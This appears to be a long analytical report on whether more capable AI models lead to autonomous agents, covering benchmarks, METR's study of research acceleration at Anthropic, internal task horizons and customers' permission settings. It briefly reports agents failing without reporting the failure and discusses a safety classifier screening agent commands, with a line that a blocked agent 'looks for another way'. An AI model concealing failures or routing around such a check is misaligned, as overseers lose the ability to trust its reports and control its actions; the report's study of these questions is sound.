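In February, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI. Both tests use similar comparisons with human work, so grading is unlikely to explain the gap. GDPval's tasks are shorter, and most require research and writing rather than animation or 3D design. A very high GDPval score would mean that AI can write a document as well as a professional once somebody has defined the task and gathered the material, but that preparation is often a large part of the job.

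APEX-Agents gives folders full of duplicates and unrelated projects to the model, so a high score would show that it can also find what it needs. However, the tasks were revised to make them harder for AI and may not be typical of the work. Brand and Burnham consider an AI grader acceptable here because the rubrics mostly list facts, so the grader doesn't have to judge something like a bathroom design. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* has since reported scores of 67.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 67.4% for Fable 5 on the corporate-law tasks. The earlier 30% covered all three professions, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the increase suggests fast progress.

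Models can score higher on public tasks without getting better at the work. Mercor wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval, kept them private and compared models' scores on the public and private sets. Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% to 61.8% and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 85.2% to 57.8%, while Fable 5 fell only from 78.6% to 65.3%. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five listed models on the public tasks and the highest on the private ones. If the new tasks were only harder, the order would probably have changed less. Developers had probably tuned some models to the public tasks, perhaps without intending to. Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits from showing that private tests matter.

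Brand and Burnham's main criticism of the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents is that each gives the AI one fixed set of instructions and grades one set of results, whereas people ask questions, receive feedback and learn what a client really wants. They think even near-perfect scores would suggest that workers will delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, rather than that AI could take over whole jobs.

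A well-defined question can leave out something important, as a tax example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows. Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that selling on either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if she sold after about the end of August 2027. A good tax adviser would have warned her without being asked.

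### Tests that start near zero

Agents' Last Exam also takes its tasks from across the economy. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) appears to describe this test. It reports that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested them on work from more than 50 industries. A high score would be evidence of breadth that a test of a few professions cannot provide.

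GDPx, which SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026, takes the opposite approach. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. They therefore drew their 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect those models to be most valuable, including chip design, law, biology and AI research itself. A high score could matter a great deal for AI companies' revenue or the pace of research, but it would be almost no evidence of how well a model does administrative work.

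Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. These scores understate what the models can do, because safety filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues argue that including these refusals is reasonable when measuring usefulness but unfair when measuring intelligence. A test of autonomy should include them, because a blocked agent doesn't finish the job.

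Kan and colleagues present GDPx's low starting score as its most notable feature, because it leaves room to tell future models apart. Test designers often choose hard tasks for this reason. So neither GDPx's 19% nor GDPval's 74% is an estimate of the share of professional work that AI can do.

### Two readings of the same scores

In January 2026, when the best RLI scores were in the low single digits, RLI researcher Jason Hausenloy told The Washington Post (2026) that models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs in the economy". Six months later, the Center for AI Safety called its new results "a concrete signal of how quickly economically capable AI agents are advancing". The two statements are compatible, although critics of the scaling narrative can cite the first and supporters the second.

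The low scores are strong evidence against the claim that current agents can do professional work in general without supervision. Even *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), which considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, uses a definition that leaves out most actual jobs. But low scores don't refute the second step, from smarter models to more capable systems, if better models keep raising them. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 in nearly the same harness supports this step, though it doesn't show that larger training runs made Fable 5 better.

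The rate of increase is weaker evidence for the third step than it looks. The RLI's best score rose about sixfold in eight months. By March 2027, it would reach 100% if it rose sixfold again, 29% if it gained the same number of percentage points, and 58% if the odds of success grew by the same factor as before, as they do on many such curves. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which pattern is right, and part of the increase came from a harness improvement that developers may not be able to repeat.

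More importantly, if nobody knows in advance which projects an agent will complete, a person has to check all of them, so an agent that completes 16% of projects doesn't have 16% of a freelancer's autonomy. The third step needs agents that either succeed reliably on some recognisable kind of work, as Fable 5.1 nearly does with Epoch's basic charts, or reliably report when they have failed. Astra's mistaken finding and GPT-5.5's bathroom are cases where the agent didn't report its failure.

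### Evidence that would separate them

Running Opus 4.6 in the July harness, with the same critic and time limit, would show how much of the increase on the RLI comes from the models. If it scored 4% again, the second step would look strong. If it scored 12%, most of the increase would be due to the software around the model.

The tests also need a human score for comparison. The RLI compares AI with the professional who won the original job, but a second competent freelancer would sometimes do worse. Epoch could give its 11 tasks to new employees, with one attempt each and no help. If they met 80% of the rubric, a model's score of 65% would look much closer to ordinary work than it does against a standard of 100%.

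For the third step, the most useful number would be how often people accept the projects that the critic agent approves. The RLI's testers should be able to calculate this from completed runs. If the critic approved 100 of Fable 5's projects and people accepted 38, a client would still have to inspect every one. If it approved only 40 and people accepted 36, the client could use the 40 approved projects after light checks and send the other 200 to freelancers.

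## AI agents inside the companies that build them

The research departments of AI companies are probably the best place to look for agents that work alone. The users are experts, they get new models first, and much of their work is software. These departments also matter because an agent that speeds up research at Anthropic or OpenAI helps build its own successor.

### From a better model to faster research, and back

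Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages. A better model can do more research work. That work adds to the company's total research effort, which also depends on people and compute. More effort then produces a better model.

Such a loop can speed up research without causing runaway acceleration. Suppose a new generation of models used to take a year, but today's model doubles the speed of research, so the next generation takes six months. If every generation doubles the speed again, the following ones take three months, then six weeks, and any number of generations would fit within a year. If later generations only maintain the doubled speed, a new one arrives every six months. Cotra (2026) has the first case in mind when she says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence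 within a year.

We can't tell which case we are in from a large rise in code output. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, argued in a LessWrong post that code output can rise much more than research speeds up. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times faster. The researcher then finishes projects 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his model.

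### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the investigation. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

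The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts it on the same timeline as public models.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
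| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The third row is as important as the second. Its range comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem Lewis raised about scores without a natural unit. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

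METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, then without AI Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster, which is a plausible commercial reason. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word for the part of the argument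 that would best separate AI's contribution from other factors. The finding that no obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration over the next year is especially hard to assess, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### Other reasons for the faster pace

The doubling surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Others accepted that Anthropic had sped up but questioned the cause.

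The best alternative explanation comes from a November comment on LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who pointed out that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

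METR partly agrees, since it thought that factors other than AI help probably played a large role in late 2025. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a one-time jump, but nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a lasting change. The two explanations differ in what they predict for Anthropic's later progress, which would follow a steeper straight line if the cause was late reinforcement learning but should keep getting steeper if it was a compounding feedback loop.

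dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a middle position also fits well. In that version, Anthropic's scores jumped once with the arrival of its Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. There are too few models on the chart to rule this out.

Later in November, METR replotted OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss and found that progress had sped up around March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that AI's help isn't needed to explain the speedup. According to gw, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, so when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once. This fits SemiAnalysis's account of OpenAI's pretraining troubles, and gw reasonably called it the leading explanation.

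Public research shows little sign of a general acceleration. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, collected records of improvement on seven problems, such as training a small language model quickly and compressing text. None showed a clear change of pace, although AI had contributed to two of them. By contrast, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results had sped up. Long-studied optimisation problems may have little room left for improvement, and AI companies have far more compute for their agents than most outside researchers do. Still, if agents were already doubling the speed of machine-learning research everywhere, these records should show some sign of it.

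### Faster, with people in charge

METR's findings are mostly about AI helping people rather than doing research alone. One Anthropic researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try many more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. In an earlier review of Anthropic's staff surveys, METR (2026) had objected to small samples and leading framing, and had found that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if the estimate is accurate, an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for chips, or turn up nothing useful.

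METR concluded that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

METR's separate summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 reaches a similar view by a different method. After using the model through Anthropic's programming interface and receiving some information from the company, METR judged it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. These observations date from 23 September, before METR finished its work inside Anthropic. In June, METR had said of the earlier Mythos 5 only that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. A model that falls well short of full automation can still change how fast a laboratory works.

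Anthropic's safety policy reflects this by setting a threshold for acceleration as well as one for full automation. According to Cotra, a model reaches the acceleration threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. According to Brinsa, the report that Anthropic published in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though one that fell short of doubling the pace of research. In the unpublished version that METR read, the company's central estimate was only slightly under a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already reached the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic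 said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### The work OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has published more about what its agents do, including two 2026 reports titled *Research acceleration*. The second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, appeared on 18 November. The first, from September, explains how the company measures success. An AI classifier decides whether coding agents succeeded at real tasks that people in OpenAI's research organisation delegated to them. OpenAI sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and leaves out those whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine.

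This method has a great advantage over a benchmark, because nobody picked the tasks for being easy to score. But the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index passed two to three times as many projects as human judges did, and OpenAI's classifier could overcount successes in the same way. The excluded tasks might also be harder or easier than those included. And the sample changes as researchers learn what to delegate, so success rates from different months cover different work.

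The November results vary greatly by type of task. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes that work as done without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Agents are supposed to be best at coding, so that failure rate is a reason not to treat software as one kind of work.

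People still intervene often in longer tasks. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The agents had become popular for fixing research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came.

None of this has discouraged the researchers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. By November, the top users were using $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. The number of experiments per researcher was also at a record high in August, though OpenAI noted that its supply of compute had grown too. It warned that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do will increasingly limit how fast work proceeds.

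Google reports less acceleration than either rival. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but reports that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. This finding is compatible with Anthropic's experience only if the companies differ in how well they use their models or in what they count as acceleration.

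### A gap of 33 times

On 21 November Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmarks imply. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses matching models, so differences in model age don't explain the gap.

Naam gets the longer figures by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. A similar conversion can be done roughly with numbers from earlier in this report. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the index rose by 21 points and METR's 50% horizon grew from about 5 minutes to 3.6 hours, so the horizon doubled every 3.9 points on average. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points more than GPT-5, or about four further doublings. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so GPT-6 Astra's should be about seven hours.

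The internal horizons are far shorter. Naam also compares them with a reconstructed frontier horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal figures in the matched comparison, its benchmark-based horizons were between six and seven hours, close to the rough estimate above.

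Agents complete four in five delegated tasks that are twelve minutes long, with no second attempt allowed. That is very short compared with the work of the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Agents can handle much longer tasks if a success rate of about 50% is acceptable, since they finish nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours.

### Three objections

The first of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the index might be the wrong measure to convert. The conversion is fragile, because a four-point error in the index changes the horizon by a factor of two. But to explain a 33-fold gap, the index would have to overstate the model's ability by about 20 points, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. METR's newer tests also give a similar result without the index. They reportedly put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week. METR's 80%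 horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% ones, which implies an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours.

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. It could well be somewhat ahead, and it hasn't published comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible. But a 33-fold difference is five doublings, which would take 18 months at the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's latest measurements. On Epoch AI's software-engineering index, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by only three points. An 18-month lead is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's models can't yet make major contributions to training on their own.

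The third objection concerns impossible tasks. METR removes tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. Every such request counts as a failure, however able the agent is. The table is based on an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. It uses METR's type of curve and adds a share of impossible tasks at every task length.

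| Share of tasks that are impossible | Length at which 80% of all tasks succeed | Success on three-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 90% |
| 10% | 3.6 hours | 81% |
| 15% | 1.6 hours | 77% |
| 19% | 15 minutes | 73% |

If 19% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls almost to OpenAI's level, and if more than 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon. So the objection is strong against the headline figure, but it does much less to explain the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. About half of those tasks would have to be impossible, which seems too many for expert users who pay attention to what their agents can do.

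### Strangers and insiders

A better explanation for much of the gap may be that METR and OpenAI base their task times on different people. METR times people who are new to a task, and in its small test on its own software, these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a six-hour task on METR's scale might count as 20 minutes to a little over an hour of work at OpenAI.

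At 80% success, that adjustment would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. At 50% success, it could close the gap entirely, since a working week is 10 to 20 times as long as two to four hours. The gap that remains at 80% would then come from impossible tasks, vague instructions and work whose difficulty has little to do with its length. This explanation is tentative because METR's test was small and OpenAI's estimates may not assume that an insider does the work.

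If this explanation is right, the internal figures show that an agent at OpenAI still works like a talented newcomer, not that the benchmarks are wrong about the models. Naam's practical conclusion would still hold, because the company needs agents that can do what its own staff do. But a harness that gives agents knowledge of the company's code and history might solve the problem, as Aschenbrenner expected when he wrote about unhobbling, and the harness could improve much faster than the models.

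### Why research can speed up while horizons stay short

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. Explaining it to an agent takes 10 minutes, and checking the result takes another 20. The agent succeeds 46% of the time, and when it fails the researcher does the task by hand. On average, the task now takes 127 minutes of the researcher's time, which makes the work 1.4 times as fast. Running several agents at once could add to the gain, as could trying experiments that nobody would have bothered with before.

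If the same agent had to complete a project of ten such tasks with nobody catching its failures, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 0.04%. The same agents can therefore double research speed and still have an 80% horizon of minutes, because people supply the judgement and deal with the failures. The gain depends on failures being easy to spot. A researcher who believed GPT-6 Astra's faulty pilot experiment at Epoch AI would have lost more time than the agent saved.

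The two findings also measure different things. METR's doubling is in the rate at which scores rise on well-specified tests, and it is uncertain how well those scores reflect ability at open-ended research. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on the tests but much less than twice as fast at choosing which experiments to run. The feedback loop would then exist but be weaker than the index suggests, because choosing experiments is part of the work that limits progress on the next model.

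Davidson finds the evidence more impressive. He reasons that if extra research labour has already doubled the pace without running short of compute, the strictest views about bottlenecks must be wrong, though he thinks compute could still become the limit later. His argument depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the acceleration, and the evidence for that claim is the most heavily redacted.

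For the loop to lead to autonomy, agents' success on real research tasks has to keep rising. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. Progress on real work could be slow, or researchers could have given better agents harder tasks, as OpenAI says they did earlier in the year, which would hold the success rate down even while the agents improved. OpenAI could find out which by running each new model on a fixed sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in June.

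## How much autonomy customers give to deployed agents

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give an agent and when to check the results. Other customers make the same choices, usually with less knowledge of the model and more to lose from a mistake. The developer decides how much an agent may do before it has to ask permission, customers loosen or tighten that setting, and in some industries a regulator sets the upper limit. These decisions determine an agent's autonomy, whereas in the scaling narrative autonomy follows once a system is capable enough.

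### One coding agent, three settings

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any point.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences.
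4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or before consequential actions.
5. Observer: the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but not steer it.

Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry uses one for self-driving.

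Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work at several of these levels. The table shows how it would handle two actions in the web shop under three of its permission settings. In auto mode, a separate automatic check called a classifier screens each action before it runs.

| Setting | Correcting the checkout page | Deleting rows from the live order database | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
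| Manual approval | Asks the owner first | Asks the owner first | 2 |
| Auto mode | Goes ahead | The classifier should block it, and the agent looks for another way or asks the owner | 4 |
| Bypass permissions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Almost 5 |

The last setting falls short of level 5 only because the owner can still interrupt and redirect the agent. The model and its tools are the same in every row, so none of the difference in autonomy comes from scale. The main argument of Feng and colleagues is likewise that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from ability.

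An agent's ability still affects which autonomy setting makes sense. Feng and colleagues suggest a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a target success rate, a person helps a little more in each round, at first only approving or rejecting actions and later giving advice, until the agent reaches the target. A better model should need less help and qualify for a higher level of autonomy. The third step of the scaling narrative is therefore plausible as a claim about how much autonomy an agent could use well, but it doesn't follow that customers will grant that much.

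### Similar models at opposite ends of the scale

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 prominent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, people set up an agent at level 1 or 2, but once deployed it often ran at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email or a database change could start it with nobody present.

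Most of these products ran on models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, so differences between models probably explain little of the variation in autonomy. For example, ChatGPT Agent paused for user approval at checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser continued without it.

The index is based on public documents, not tests of the agents, and describes each product in its most capable configuration. Its autonomy levels are therefore closer to upper limits than to what customers usually allow. Developers had documented a way to pause or stop the agent for only 20 of the 30 products, and had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model, for only four.

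### Ten steps, then a person

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Where step counts were available, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, the team had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom only within each task. Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely, and it worked in a sandbox where its mistakes couldn't reach live systems.

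These teams had good models, since 17 of the 20 used closed models, mostly from the leading laboratories. They limited autonomy on purpose to keep their agents reliable. For some teams, a smarter model did not automatically make the system more capable. They kept older models running because a newer one broke instructions and checks that the team had written around the old one's behaviour.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for late 2026 or for companies in general. But the typical figure for coding agents was similar. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that one instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Novices' instructions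 typically led to five actions and experts' to 12. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

### Do people hold capable agents back?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Because it rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang". It also pointed out that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours.

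That comparison is weaker than it looks, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the work, and an agent seven times as fast would finish it in about 43 minutes, roughly the length of those longest runs. Few owners would let an agent work unsupervised at the 50% success rate behind METR's figure.

Anthropic's data on its own employees better support the scaling narrative. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Capability and autonomy rose together, at least among expert users at Anthropic, which makes the tool.

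By spring 2026 the longest runs had grown again. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which covers companies that use Claude Code, reports a 99.9th percentile run length of 94 minutes and a median of one minute. Some of that time was idle. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

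Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely than new users to let it work on its own and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's February study found that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

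By summer, manual approval had become a formality for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were paying attention to what the agent intended to do, if not to each command.

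Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one routine approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

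The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a company's database. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. But the result fits earlier research on security warnings, which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it (summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. When Anthropic introduced the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it still recommended isolated environments.

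Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. An agent that is nominally at level 2 can therefore operate close to level 5.

In the same survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the autonomy they reported, while differences between activities explained only 2%. Agents are much better at some kinds of development work than others, so if autonomy simply followed ability, it should vary a lot from one activity to another. Personal habit seems to matter far more than the type of work, although the sample was not representative and the remaining 70% of the variation could include developers judging particular activities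 differently.

### The cost of checking

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, it randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. With AI, they wrote less code themselves but spent time prompting, waiting and reviewing the output.

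A second trial, which began that August, had more favourable results. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

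Self-reports are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew how much developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Checking also limits how much of the extra output reaches users. O'Reilly reports an analysis by CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests and builds for software teams. Activity on its service rose 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main version of the software fell 7%. Most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that agents reduced their workload, yet 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code. Developers can respond by reviewing less, which gives the agent more autonomy even if no one has decided that it should have more.

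### Klarna's chatbot and the people it still needs

Customer service involves shorter tasks than software development, but mistakes reach customers directly. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its chatbot, built with OpenAI, was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 people. Klarna also claimed that the average conversation time had fallen from 11 minutes to two and that repeat inquiries were down by 25% (Fortune, 2024).

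In May 2025 Klarna began hiring people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that customers must always be able to reach a human, and Fortune (2025) presented this as an admission that the company had gone too far. Customer Experience Dive describes a pilot in which AI handles the easy cases and remote workers with flexible hours take the rest.

The retreat was only partial. Siemiatkowski later said that AI was getting more customer service work and handling 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people, according to OODA Loop. In February 2026, he expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because the company would not replace people who left, according to Fortune (2026).

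Klarna's estimates of how many workers its chatbot equals are a poor measure of how much the chatbot does alone. In its first month the chatbot had 2.3 million chats, or about 3,300 for each of the 700 workers Klarna said the chatbot matched. The later claim works out to about 1,600 errands per worker. The later cases may have been harder, or Klarna may have changed how it counts. The division of work is more informative. Klarna gives the chatbot routine questions and lets customers reach a person for others.

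### Claude runs a shop

Anthropic tested much broader autonomy in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, an AI safety company. Claude chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work.

In *Project Vend* (June 2025), Anthropic reported that the model lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let staff talk it into discounts, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. These were mostly failures of business judgement. The model could easily handle each step, such as finding a supplier or answering a message.

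A second phase, which Anthropic described that December, went better. The shop had newer models, records of customers and costs, and a procedure that made Claude check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. It mostly stopped losing money, and Anthropic considered such procedures one of the most useful changes. But the models improved at the same time, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The customers were Anthropic's own staff, who enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper, so an ordinary shop might have been easier to run.

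### Agents with access to a wallet

Consumer agents now have similar powers. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, for higher-tier subscribers in September and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Dots can browse, send email and buy things without being asked, using any accounts the user connects. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

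Those numbers show that many people are willing to try an agent that can act for them, but they don't measure how often people let it spend money unchecked or how often it gets a purchase wrong. An owner who connects only a calendar gives the agent far less autonomy than one who connects a bank card, even if both use the same agent.

Klarna has also announced an assistant of this kind. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) promises that the assistant will find and buy a product and that the customer won't pay until it arrives. Delayed payment makes a wrong purchase easier to undo, which might persuade customers to allow more autonomy even if the model hasn't improved.

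### Taxis without drivers

Driverless taxis reached full autonomy more slowly. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. These cars are level 4 of 5 on the car industry's scale, meaning they need no driver but work only within set areas and conditions. Waymo has since added cities one by one.

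Much of Waymo's work had little to do with improving its driving model. The company mapped each area in detail, fitted several types of sensor and backup systems for steering and braking, and employed remote staff to advise when a car's software could not confidently choose an action. For years, employees sat behind the wheel during tests. Waymo also built a record that regulators and the public could examine. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers, estimates that the company's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

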